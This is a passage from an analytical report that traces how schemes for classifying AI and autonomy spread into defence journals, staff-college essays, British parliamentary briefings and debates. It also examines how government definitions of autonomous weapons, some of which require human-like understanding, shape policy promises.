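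The task force made these criticisms because it wanted more autonomy in the armed forces. It complained that commanders were neglecting proven functions such as automatic landing, and that talk of levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines. It insisted that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. That is a sensible warning to a designer, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether a particular weapon may attack without a further command. The three-part framework describes a system better than levels do, but it doesn't assign the system to a class that a rule could permit or forbid. The task force also based its case against levels on its own review and observations, without comparing projects that had used levels with similar projects that hadn't.

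The framework did reach Pentagon planners. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Defense Department's autonomy research group, repeated the board's definition of autonomy and its recommendation to adopt the three-part framework.

### From control loops to killer robots

In engineering, a control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. A person who does the comparing and correcting, such as a driver keeping to a lane, is part of the loop. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divided the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the second phase, engineers modelled the entire closed loop, including the human operator. Military phrases such as "in the loop"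 probably come from this usage, although the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

Engineers also had their own meaning for "out of the loop". *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discussed "out-of-the-loop performance problems", which arise when operators lose touch with a process that a machine is running. In this sense, an operator could fall out of the loop during a shift while still being able to stop the machine. The usual choice had been to give a task either to the person or to the machine, but researchers had more recently proposed intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved, so that they would understand the situation better.

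Human Rights Watch brought the loop terms to a much larger audience in November 2012, when it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report notes that robotic weapons were already "often divided" by whether a person commands each attack, supervises or does neither. It also quotes a US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions, rather than in it.

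Human Rights Watch added its campaign for a ban, and the three terms made clear to newcomers which weapons it would cover. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, observed that people had previously confused worries about autonomous weapons with worries about drones. It credited the report with sharpening the idea of the "killer robot" by distinguishing between the three classes. A remotely piloted drone had a human in the loop, so the proposed ban would not cover it.

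The terms were less helpful for weapons that fire within seconds. One example in the report is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies each target, which would put a human in the loop. The writer Peter Singer wrote that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that few operators are willing to overrule the machine. By his account the human is on the loop, and by the engineers' standard may well be out of it. Germany's Mantis can open fire 4.5 seconds after detecting a projectile, and the sources disagreed on or did not address whether the operator who "monitors" it can override it.

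Human Rights Watch's rule about supervision too limited to be meaningful was a sound correction for such cases, but it requires a judgement about the supervisor's time, information and attention, which is lost when people repeat only the three labels.

By 2018, some delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons were moving away from terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, welcomed the change at the August session, calling these "broad, brush-stroke terms" (ICRAC, 2018). It also criticised complex definitions of autonomy and supported the Red Cross's approach of focusing on a weapon's critical functions.

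ICRAC wanted negotiators to learn from 30 years of research on supervisory control, the field that produced the ten levels. It set out three conditions for human control. A commander or operator should understand the target area well enough to notice changes since the attack was planned. Someone should think actively about every attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm to others. And there should be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. A half-second veto might barely satisfy the last condition, but it clearly fails the second. These conditions are harder to check than a label, because an inspector would have to study the crew and its circumstances as well as the weapon.

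### The ladder returns

Ten years after the Defense Science Board advised against levels, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) presented five of them near the front, in a diagram called the "Autonomy Spectrum Framework":

| Step | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person operates the system |
| 2. Operator assistance | The system assists the operator |
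| 3. Task autonomy | The operator starts a pre-set task, and the system carries it out independently |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | The operator selects an action, and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions |
| 5. Highly autonomous | The system makes independent decisions within goals that people have set |

The middle steps have names much like those of the levels for driving automation, though that doesn't establish where the ministry got them. The steps are more obviously connected to the scale of narrow, general and super AI. The diagram shows the technologies that make the steps possible beneath them. Narrow AI starts at step three, and general AI appears only under step five. A reader could easily conclude that highly autonomous weapons can't be built until general AI exists.

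The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that operators can program Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile in advance to search a specific area and to identify, track and strike vehicles there. British forces first used it in combat in Afghanistan in 2009. An assessor might put it at step three, because an operator starts a pre-set task, or at step five, because the missile selects a vehicle within a goal that people have set. The wording of the steps doesn't make clear which is right, but neither rating requires general AI.

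The ministry added that the right amount of human oversight and control depends on the system's design, the mission and the circumstances. The UK Parliament's December 2023 explainer on the Lords committee's report reprinted the five steps and this caveat. It also noted that a weapon can have autonomy in some critical functions but not others, and therefore recommended separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The five steps don't capture that difference, so anyone classifying a weapon that finds targets by itself but needs permission to fire must either choose one step for the whole weapon or classify each function separately.

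Using it twice is close to what the better defenders of levels recommend. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems*, an article co-written by the computer scientist Daniel Giffhorn, reports the philosopher Niels Gottschalk-Mazouz's view that technical autonomy comes in degrees. He thinks we should now distinguish these degrees more finely, for example as remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous, or with something like the five levels for cars. He also divides a mission into monitoring, building options, selecting one and implementing it, and allows each part its own level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated nearly the same four functions in 2000.

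Levels are useful shorthand between people who know the system. A crew that hears "level five for firing, level eight for navigation" quickly learns what it has to do, and designers can compare intermediate levels to find one that keeps operators alert. The board's objections apply fully to a single number in a strategy or procurement plan, where most readers cannot find out what it refers to, but much less to a level given for a named function and operating mode.

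AI agents raise the same difficulty. The three-level ranking by Adewumi and colleagues, for instance, gives each system a single level. An office agent might search the web and draft contracts without asking anyone, yet need a manager's approval for every payment. Its employer needs to know that payments require approval, which a single level for the whole agent doesn't show.

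## How did these schemes reach defence journals, staff colleges and parliaments?

Officers and politicians usually pick up these schemes from introductory material, such as blog posts, dictionaries, textbooks and briefing papers. Writers sometimes cite their source in a footnote, but more often they present the classes as common knowledge, and we can't tell whether they came from a popular article, a textbook or a colleague.

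### A blog post at the Canadian Forces College

The most clearly documented borrowing is in *Artificial Intelligence* (Barker, 2019), a student essay of about 2,500 words. Major James R. Barker wrote it in October 2018 for a course at the Canadian Forces College, which prepares officers for staff and command posts. He set out to explain AI to land forces and suggest uses for it. He used Tim Urban's three levels of AI, or calibers, as his "lens", described Urban as a writer, illustrator and TED speaker, and linked to Urban's blog in a footnote. Like Urban, he told readers that AI is the software inside a robot, not the robot itself.

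Barker added that the terms were not specific to Urban and were "generally accepted throughout the scientific community". He was right that they were not specific to Urban, but he gave no source for their general acceptance. Many researchers used the words "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" in 2018, but they disagreed about what AGI meant, and someone can use all three words without believing that AI comes in three levels.

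Barker used the levels to divide his subject. Because only narrow AI existed, he discussed the six "warfighting functions" of US Army doctrine in terms of that level. These functions include intelligence, fires (artillery and similar weapons) and sustainment (supplies and services). He kept general AI and superintelligence for a conceptual discussion of law and ethics, where he wrote that people remained responsible for decisions "for now", and that nobody knew who would be responsible in a future where software decides what to do next. Yet he had already suggested that a platform with machine learning could clear routes and carry out counter-fire missions (shooting back at enemy artillery). A commander who used narrow AI for these tasks would face the question of responsibility immediately.

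Barker also put very different things in his narrow class: software that can do only one thing, big data, data analytics and machine learning. He took definitions from Dictionary.com and defined big data as processing data sets so large that they require vast computing resources. Ordinary database software can do that, and the size of the data doesn't make a program intelligent. He called machine learning the current pinnacle of narrow AI, but it is a method that researchers who hope to build general AI also use.

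The college attached a disclaimer that the essay gives its author's opinions, not necessarily Canadian government policy. The essay is good evidence that an officer could present a blogger's levels as settled science in coursework, but we can't tell from it whether the college taught them or anyone acted on what Barker wrote.

### Three monographs and three waves

Around the same time, three US Army majors wrote monographs on AI at the School of Advanced Military Studies in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. All three distinguished narrow from general AI. The same academic, Daniel Cox, supervised all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had had different supervisors. Like Barker's essay, the monographs represent only their authors' views.

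Oliva (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Operational Art*, considered only existing narrow AI and asked how it could help commanders and their staffs. His two cases were Watson, the IBM computer that won the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and AlphaGo, together with its successor AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and gained or lost a point for each game. Within 40 days, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Oliva wrote that this was still narrow AI, however human it might seem.

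The label "narrow AI" helped Oliva keep expectations down. Doctors were using Watson to help plan cancer treatment, and some critics were disappointed that it couldn't make predictions or cure the disease. Oliva attributed their disappointment to the gap between the narrow AI that existed and the general AI of science fiction. But he still credited the narrow machines with minds. He looked up "think" in Merriam-Webster's dictionary, found "to form or have in the mind", and concluded that machines can think if a computer's processor counts as a brain, an assumption that Searle's Chinese room argument addresses.

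Griesmyer (2018) used the distinction in *Artificial Intelligence* to warn the Army about hype. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". The hardware was too weak to fulfil such promises. After a discouraging official report on machine translation in 1966, American funders began to withdraw. In 1981 Japan's government set out to build computers with general intelligence, and the failure of that project contributed to a second collapse. Griesmyer feared that another cycle of inflated hopes and disappointment would give Russia and China the advantage, but the collapse he feared has not come.

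Griesmyer's stronger objection was that a scale based on human intelligence has no agreed unit. A task force of the American Psychological Association had reported that two dozen prominent theorists, asked to define intelligence, gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. He proposed a functional framework that relates what an algorithm does to the kind of problem it is used for: simple, complicated, complex or chaotic. His worked examples included an algorithm for delivering fuel, which a supply officer could use without having an opinion on general intelligence.

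Pritchard's *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (2019) drew on four schemes within about ten pages: narrow and general AI, levels of autonomy, the loop terms and the "three waves" of AI. Pritchard credited the waves to a 2016 US government research plan, though people usually associate them with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the first wave, programs follow rules people have written. In the second, they find patterns in data through machine learning. The third, still experimental when he wrote, would combine explainable reasoning, teamwork with people and some ability to generalise.

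The waves distinguish systems by how engineers built them, so an inspector with access to the software can often tell the first two apart. Pritchard put the chess computer Deep Blue in the first wave and AlphaGo in the second. Hintze had classed both as reactive machines, and both are narrow on the narrow, general and super scale. The difference between the first two waves matters to anyone who has to test a weapon, because engineers can read a written rule but must experiment to find out what a neural network has learned. The third wave has the same weakness as Urban's higher calibers, since it described what researchers hoped to build.

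Pritchard took Sheridan and Verplank's levels from a 2014 doctoral dissertation. He knew that the Defense Science Board had advised against levels, and replied in a footnote that developers might do without them but commanders would still find them useful, because armies already have a similar scale. A commander can control subordinates closely or give them an aim and let them decide how to achieve it. Pritchard thought commanders could adjust a machine's autonomy in the same way, allowing less when they worried most about risk and more when they needed speed. This is a sensible use of a scale, although a commander would still need to know which function the level applied to.

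Pritchard changed the meaning of the loop terms. Human Rights Watch had counted a human as "in the loop" only if a person commands each attack. Under Pritchard's definitions, which he based on a 2016 Defense Science Board study, a human is in the loop if a person sets the operating limits and issues new rules when the environment changes, and on the loop if the machine can adjust its own mission under general oversight. A weapon that picks its own targets within fixed limits could therefore have a human "in the loop" by Pritchard's definition but "out of the loop" by Human Rights Watch's. A minister's promise to keep humans in the loop would permit different weapons depending on which definition applied.

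### The four types as levels

Hintze's scheme reached military readers through Sandboxx, an American news site for service members. Its article on AI credited Hintze but described his categories as ratings of a system's complexity and capability, which readers could think of as levels through which AI progresses. Hintze had distinguished the types by what a machine can represent.

Two of the definitions also changed. Sandboxx described reactive machines as unable to learn. Hintze's examples included AlphaGo, which had learned to play from examples and practice. The new definition would move it up to limited memory. Theory of mind changed more, from an understanding of other beings to "some degree of self-awareness that falls short of true sentience", which is a weaker form of the top level. This makes the four types easier to rank, but it removes the ability that Hintze thought machines would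 need to live among people.

The article placed all of today's AI on the second level and said this was less impressive than many readers might have thought. It was meant to reassure people that AI wasn't sentient, and a rough ladder is good enough for that. But someone choosing between a target-recognition program and a tool for scheduling aircraft repairs would learn only that both are on level two. The article also argued that "AI" is more a marketing term than a technical one, and that the systems called AI have little in common apart from the aim of thinking or acting like rational humans, which is hard to reconcile with putting them all on one level.

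### Two journal articles

Articles in military journals go through editors and reach more readers than coursework. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) brought one of Bostrom's ideas to the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, which Marine Corps University Press publishes. Ben Zweibelson, a retired infantry officer who directed US Space Command's Strategic Innovation Group, complained that his profession discussed AI almost entirely in terms of tactics and equipment. He wanted it to consider a "singleton", a single authority that makes decisions for all of human civilisation and can solve every major problem of global coordination. An AI singleton might end war, but it might also provoke a catastrophic war between those who had a singleton and those still trying to build their own.

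Bostrom allowed that a singleton could be a political order, and a superintelligent machine that had to share power wouldn't be one, so the term doesn't describe a level of intelligence. But Zweibelson was mainly interested in a machine that would reach general intelligence, then superintelligence, and might then develop itself until it was hundreds of thousands of times beyond the smartest human. This closely resembles Urban's progression from narrow AI to superintelligence. The resemblance doesn't show that Zweibelson borrowed from Urban, because both men drew on Bostrom's book.

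Zweibelson called the AI of 2023 "narrowly exceptional". His example was Watson, which could not have coped with a single change to the rules of Jeopardy! until programmers adjusted it. The description fit Watson, but by 2023 people were using language models for many tasks that nobody had programmed separately. Zweibelson thought a singleton was probably decades or even centuries away. He defended writing about it by recalling that in 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times had suggested that a flying machine might take ten million years. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it doesn't make any particular forecast more likely. Unlike Barker and Oliva, who had used the classes to limit themselves to existing machines, Zweibelson used them to discuss machines that might come later.

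A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine questioned strategists' assumption that machines can reproduce biological intelligence, on which they base long-term plans. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, predicted that about a third of advanced militaries would probably be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Japan planned to replace attack and observation helicopters with uncrewed aircraft and manage with 1,000 fewer personnel. If machines can't acquire the necessary abilities, such plans will fail however well the armed forces carry them out. The contributor found the distinction between narrow and general AI useful but insufficient, because a planner can accept it and still assume that narrow AI will keep improving until it is reliable.

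The evidence included several failures of AI systems. An image-recognition system identified an apple as an iPod because it had a label saying "iPod" on it. An amateur beat one of the best Go programs with a fairly simple trick. US marines evaded a DARPA system for detecting people by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop thinks AI will always make such mistakes because computation can't produce understanding, an argument he bases partly on Searle's Chinese room. A military journal had thus returned to whether computation can produce understanding, the question that "strong AI" originally named.

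The contributor did not endorse Bishop's conclusion, and part of it now looks wrong. Bishop held that AI would never carry knowledge from one domain to another and would therefore stay narrow. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. That doesn't refute Searle's argument, but a commander deciding whether to trust a detector mainly needs to know how often people with cardboard boxes get past it, and trials can measure that without settling the philosophical dispute.

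### The Lords exchange of June 2023

Parliamentary evidence is a step closer to law, because committees use it to advise governments. The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee had been hearing witnesses for about three months when it met on 22 June 2023. Lord Houghton, a former head of Britain's armed forces, first warned that the committee had reached the dangerous stage of having a false sense of its own competence. He then told the two witnesses that members had picked up the day before, from language in "much of our paperwork", that AI could be roughly separated into narrow, general and super-intelligence.

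He didn't name the documents. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions over the whole inquiry, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), a commentary by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that also gave evidence. The classes could have come from any of several authors, or from the committee's own briefings.

Houghton drew a legal conclusion from each class. He said super-intelligence produces outcomes beyond human comprehension, so a weapon that used it "would not be permissible on a battlefield". Weapons with narrow or general AI would be permissible if people kept some relevant control. A narrow system that only defended a ship in an obvious battle could have almost full autonomy, because complying with the law there would be relatively easy. For general AI, the question was how much control people should keep.

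The first conclusion has a reasonable argument behind it, that commanders who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't judge whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians or cause excessive harm. But that argument is about predictability, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention. It applies equally to narrow systems whose developers can't explain their outputs, including many neural networks. The ship example has a similar problem. The ship's weapon is easier to accept because it is used on open sea with few civilians, and the same narrow software would be much more dangerous near a busy port.

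General Sir Chris Deverell, who had led the UK's Joint Forces Command, answered first. He said the classical academic taxonomy had two categories, artificial general intelligence and other forms, often called narrow, and that he wasn't really familiar with the third. He understood general intelligence as the ability to do any task better than humans. That is close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence, and Deverell wondered whether Houghton meant the same thing by the word. The difference has legal consequences, because Houghton's scheme would permit a weapon with the AI Deverell described, under human control, if that AI counted as general, but forbid it if it counted as super-intelligent. The two generals would have had to agree on their terms before they could say which rule applied.

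Deverell also gave a different reason for human control, saying it was essential because machines might make mistakes, not because a machine should never make such decisions. He argued that a weapon could comply with the law if it was certain to identify the right target, choose the right munition and hit the target in a discriminate, proportionate and necessary way. No existing system came near that standard, he said, so people had to stay involved in decisions to use lethal force. His argument depends on error rates, which can be high or low in any of Houghton's three classes.

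Houghton accepted the point about words. Definitions were "an elusive and changing thing", he said, with no great commonality between them.

The other witness, the international lawyer Tsvetelina Van Benthem, added that even "human control" is not a term of the law of armed conflict, and that states could agree they needed it but fundamentally disagree about what it was. The law contains specific duties, each requiring a particular judgement about whom to attack and how. She recommended starting from those duties and clarifying them one at a time. For example, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but states have not settled how much doubt triggers that presumption. They also need to clarify whether the ban on attacking civilians covers reckless attacks or only deliberate ones. The answers would bind the user of any weapon, whatever kind of AI it contained.

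Later in the session, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain needed a definition of autonomous weapons. He recalled that an earlier British definition included the word "understanding", which he had always found slightly strange. Deverell proposed defining them by function, as hardware and software designed to detect, analyse and engage targets independently, without direct human control over individual targeting decisions. He thought it odd to have a policy against something without defining it. He said a definition would also stop people from moving from "we don't want autonomous weapons" to "we don't want AI", which he compared to rejecting electricity because it can hurt people. Within minutes, though, according to the transcript, he described the policy as being against "automated" weapons, a word that usually covers much simpler machines.

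Van Benthem accepted something like Deverell's definition as a description of shared characteristics. She worried about the condition that a weapon acts without further human "intervention", as the government worded it. Some states would say that an operator who merely approves whatever the machine suggests has not intervened.

The committee reported that December. The UK Parliament's summary of the report uses none of Houghton's three classes. It recommends definitions based on autonomy, and notes that other states have adopted flexible ones that are "technology agnostic", meaning they don't depend on the technology inside the weapon. It also recommends making human moral agency central to any international agreement. These recommendations are much closer to what the two witnesses advised than to Houghton's question, but they were only two of 35 witnesses, and others may have persuaded the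 committee.

### What peers and MPs read

Four weeks after that exchange, the House of Lords Library (2023) published a briefing for a debate on advanced AI. Busy legislators learn their terms from briefings like this one. It repeated definitions that the House of Commons Library had compiled from Stanford University research and other sources. Under these definitions, a narrow system can't adapt to a second task, and general AI did not yet exist.

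ChatGPT, which the briefing used as an example, fitted neither definition. The Library explained that large language models can do a wide range of tasks without specific training, so ChatGPT wasn't narrow AI. It wasn't general AI either, because nobody had achieved that. A peer relying on the two definitions could not have classified the system that had prompted much of the public interest.

The Library then asked ChatGPT to define the key forms of AI and printed its answer, which listed narrow AI, general AI, machine learning, deep learning, natural language processing, and robotics and automation. The list mixes ranges of ability with methods and fields of use, and a program that turns speech into text could belong to four of the six. The Library clearly labelled the passage as AI-generated and warned that such models sometimes invent things. But the narrow and general classes had still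 reached Parliament by a new route, through a model trained on web pages that repeat them.

Other parts of the briefing show how popular writing reaches a legislature. The briefing took its list of current uses of AI from IBM and a list of risks from an article by Bernard Marr, the business writer who had retold Hintze's four types without mentioning Hintze. The risks are unrelated to the four types, but a classification could reach a legislature the same way. Briefings can also remain in use for years. For a debate in January 2026 on keeping advanced AI controllable, the House of Lords Library referred peers to the 2023 briefing for more details about AI's benefits and risks.

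A glossary from POST, Parliament's science office, lists "general AI", "strong AI" and "broad AI" as other names for artificial general intelligence. It defines the term as an often theoretical form of AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, and refers readers to its entry on superintelligence.

Parliamentarians have also heard AI classified by application. Big Innovation Centre's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) records a seminar held for them in a House of Commons committee room, two weeks after the Lords exchange. Daniel Hulme, the head of the AI company Satalia, told them this was the best way to think about AI. He named six applications: automating tasks, generating content, representing humans, extracting insights from data, making complex decisions and augmenting people. A system can fit more than one category, but an MP who knows that a department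 wants AI for complex decisions can immediately ask who checks them, a question the word "narrow" is less likely to prompt.

These examples show that borrowing happens, but not how often. They are all in English, and the parliamentary ones are all British. To measure how common borrowing is, someone would have to review all the papers on AI from one staff college or legislature over several years, including those that classify AI differently or don't classify it at all.

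### Superintelligence in the 2025 and 2026 debates

In later debates, legislators were more worried about superintelligence itself than about weapons. Baroness Lloyd answered a written question about superintelligent AI for the British government on 17 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the official record. She wrote that there was considerable debate and uncertainty around both artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, but that the government had to take the possibility of their development seriously. A ministerial answer states the government's position, so it has much more authority than a student's essay or a peer's question. It still isn't a rule, and Lloyd's answer set out no difference in how the two kinds of system would be treated.

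In evidence to a committee of MPs and peers, the American professor and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said he wanted narrow superintelligent systems for specific problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, and as little progress as possible on general superintelligence (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He treated how good a system is and how many things it can do as separate questions, and wanted limits on systems that are both superintelligent and general. Urban's scale, by contrast, has no category for a narrow superintelligence.

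Yampolskiy's advice and Houghton's reasoning lead to different conclusions, since Yampolskiy welcomed superhuman ability if it was confined to one problem. But he was speaking about AI as a whole, and being narrow wouldn't make a weapon safe. A program that only finds and attacks people is narrow, and the better it is at this task, the more people it could kill.

Yampolskiy also suggested telling the two kinds of research apart by their training data. General superintelligence needs very diverse data, basically everything available, while a system for a biological problem might need only DNA. A regulator could check the data before the system was finished, which most of these schemes don't allow. He admitted that the restriction would at best delay the problem.

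The other witness, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studies AI at work and in education. He described AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", very good at some unexpected things and very bad at others, and thought the most likely future was a "jagged general intelligence". A single level can't describe such uneven abilities, much as one autonomy score can't describe a drone. Mollick also gave an example of how badly experts had predicted progress. In 2022, the best forecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in 2025.

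In January 2026 the Lords debated superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko thought the best definition of superintelligence was in a Google DeepMind paper on general intelligence, as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records. The paper ranks AI on five levels by comparison with people, from "emerging", which matches an unskilled person, to "superhuman", which outperforms everyone. It separately distinguishes narrow from general systems, which allows for the narrow superintelligence that Yampolskiy wanted. The minister who replied credited Tarassenko with bringing "precision to the definitions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), but would not speculate about further legislation.

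Five days later, Lord Ranger used the terms less precisely in the same chamber. He spoke of "artificial general intelligence—the singularity", and said that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows, and general intelligence might or might not bring it about. At the 2023 seminar, Hulme had used "singularity" for job losses and for ubiquitous surveillance. Yampolskiy had told the human rights committee that prediction markets expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, "depending on the definitions".

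## How did human-like understanding become part of official definitions of autonomous weapons?

In May 2010 the UK Ministry of Defence published a short doctrine note on the vocabulary of drones. Companies were calling some aircraft "autonomous" when the armed forces considered them merely automated, and people often used both words for the same machine. The note defined an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses this understanding and its perception of its surroundings to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still provide some. Its overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

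The ministry said this meant that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware", would respond at least as well as a crewed aircraft, and would have to understand a situation as well as a human does. No aircraft in service or in development met that standard. An aircraft with very complex software still counted as automated if it followed pre-written rules and lacked human-level understanding.

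The note gave no method for finding out whether an aircraft understood anything. Its size classes, by contrast, were based on weight, which is easy to measure. Aircraft under 150 kilograms were in Class I, those up to 600 kilograms in Class II, and heavier ones in Class III. Weight took priority over altitude, so a 15-kilogram aircraft that flew higher than others of its size stayed in Class I.

The definition soon gained authority. The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a longer note published the following March, repeated it and called it accepted doctrine. In August 2017 the ministry included it in a full doctrine publication. Within three weeks of the 2011 note, Drone Wars UK (2011) had already commented that many scientists and companies used "autonomy" in a substantially different sense.

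The ministry didn't always keep to the definition either. The 2011 note's legal discussion lists the C-RAM gun system as fully automated, but its ethics discussion a few pages later calls it an autonomous weapon system. The note also predicts that automated systems will eventually do broadly the same things as self-aware autonomous ones and be easier to certify. If that is right, two weapons could do the same damage in the same circumstances and still belong to different classes.

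### What other governments required

Other states besides Britain also had demanding definitions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from governments and international organisations, including those of France and China and a second British one, which the Foreign Office submitted to the CCW talks in 2016. The German definition comes from a statement at the same talks in April 2018, which the physicist Jürgen Altmann translated for the German parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019).

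| Government and year | What the weapon or system had to do |
|---|---|
| UK, doctrine, 2010 to 2017 | Understand higher-level intent and direction, perceive its surroundings, and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight |
| UK, CCW talks, 2016 | Understand precisely what a commander intends to do and why, then decide to take or abort action to reach the result the commander wants |
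| France, 2016 | Move, adapt to its surroundings, select a target and fire with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command; it would "most likely" be able to teach itself |
| China, 2018 | Carry enough force to kill, work without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and evolve by learning |
| Germany, CCW talks, 2018 | Be designed mainly to harm people, and perceive, reason, decide, act, evaluate and learn with no human interaction or control; the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was indispensable |

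Only the British and German definitions clearly require something like a human mind. Learning is a much weaker requirement than understanding, since a spam filter can learn from the messages people mark as junk without understanding them.

France expected the weapons in its definition to learn because engineers can't program a response to every situation that might arise in a city. A weapon that obeyed the law of war there would probably have to teach itself. It might then choose targets by criteria that nobody had given it, which would make it unpredictable. France acknowledged that such weapons "do not currently exist". The definition's most restrictive condition, which is unrelated to the mind, excludes any weapon that keeps a communication link to its commanders, even if nobody ever uses the link.

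China's definition similarly includes evolution as its fifth characteristic, meaning that the machine learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". The weapon must also be impossible to stop, so a manufacturer could keep one out of the class by fitting an off switch. The definition requires that the weapon kill people regardless of who they are, which would already break the rule of distinction, so a ban on this class would add little to existing law.

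Other governments in the collection disagreed about whether machines can make decisions. Canada had no official definition, but its defence department used one in which a system chooses its actions based partly on its understanding of "the world, itself, and the situation". Israel told the CCW that states shouldn't describe such weapons as "deciding" anything, because people always make the decisions.

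### A promise that rules out no weapon

The British definition mattered because a government promise depended on it. The 2017 doctrine said its definitions were tied to British policy on autonomous weapons and to Britain's interpretation of international law. It also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such weapons did not exist and might never exist.

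A company might offer the ministry a drone that patrols a stretch of road, recognises tanks and destroys them without human approval. To decide whether the promise covers it, an official has to ask whether the drone understands higher-level intent. It doesn't, because it matches shapes without understanding why its commander wants the tanks destroyed, and would go on attacking if the reason disappeared. Under the doctrine, the drone is therefore automated, which is the only other class. The ministry can buy it without breaking its promise, which applies only to autonomous weapons. The same reasoning applies to any weapon without understanding, however many targets it selects, so if no machine understands intent, the promise rules out no weapons.

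The drone would still have had to pass a legal review, and its users would still have had to obey the law of war. British policy also held that weapons would always be under human control. But the doctrine explained that some defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, where human control meant that a person set the parameters. On a generous reading, the drone would meet that standard because someone would choose its stretch of road and its type of target.

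In 2011 the ministry had made a stricter promise, stating in the note that it had no intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". This functional commitment would cover the imaginary drone if "intervention" meant a human decision about each attack. The ministry also wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from having an unmanned aircraft search for targets and report them to letting it fire based on its own sensor data. It thus already recognised that a machine could take over the decision to fire without being self-aware, although it expected that making such a machine comply with the law would be very difficult.

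The two British classes also leave a gap. An automated system follows pre-defined rules and is predictable, while an autonomous one understands intent. A neural network that has learned to recognise vehicles from photographs doesn't obviously fit either description. Nobody wrote its rules, and its mistakes can surprise its developers. Taddeo and Blanchard warned that weapons of this kind would either fall between the classes or be classed as automated, in which case people could overlook the problems they raise.

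General-purpose models have since made the definition harder to apply. In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems very unlikely to gain the mental abilities the definition requires. But an AI agent can now work out what a user is trying to achieve from a loosely worded instruction and plan the steps. An assessor who judges by behaviour might well say that the agent understands intent, while one who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument would say that no program understands anything. The doctrine doesn't specify which view is right, so the promise might now rule out some weapons or still rule out none, depending on the assessor.

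### The Lords report and the concept note of 2018

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised Britain's definition of autonomous weapons. This was not the committee that questioned the two generals' terms five years later. It had spent ten months taking evidence from more than 200 witnesses on the whole range of AI, from healthcare to transport. *Lords AI committee*, by the British campaign group Article 36, reports its finding that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those used elsewhere. The peers concluded that the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". They feared that Britain could drift into using more and more autonomous weapons without thinking about it.

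The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree on new wording within eight months. Army Technology reported that the committee wanted Britain to align its definition with the one used by "the rest of the world".

The rest of the world agreed less than that recommendation implied, and had no single definition for Britain to adopt. In the same month, Germany told the CCW that self-awareness was an indispensable part of the definition, and the French and Chinese definitions were also very narrow. Britain's definition certainly differed from those of the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which depend on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

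When a peer later asked about the recommendation, the government similarly replied that the CCW's group of government experts had yet to reach consensus on a definition (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*). This was true but somewhat circular, because the committee had argued that Britain's definition was one of the obstacles to consensus.

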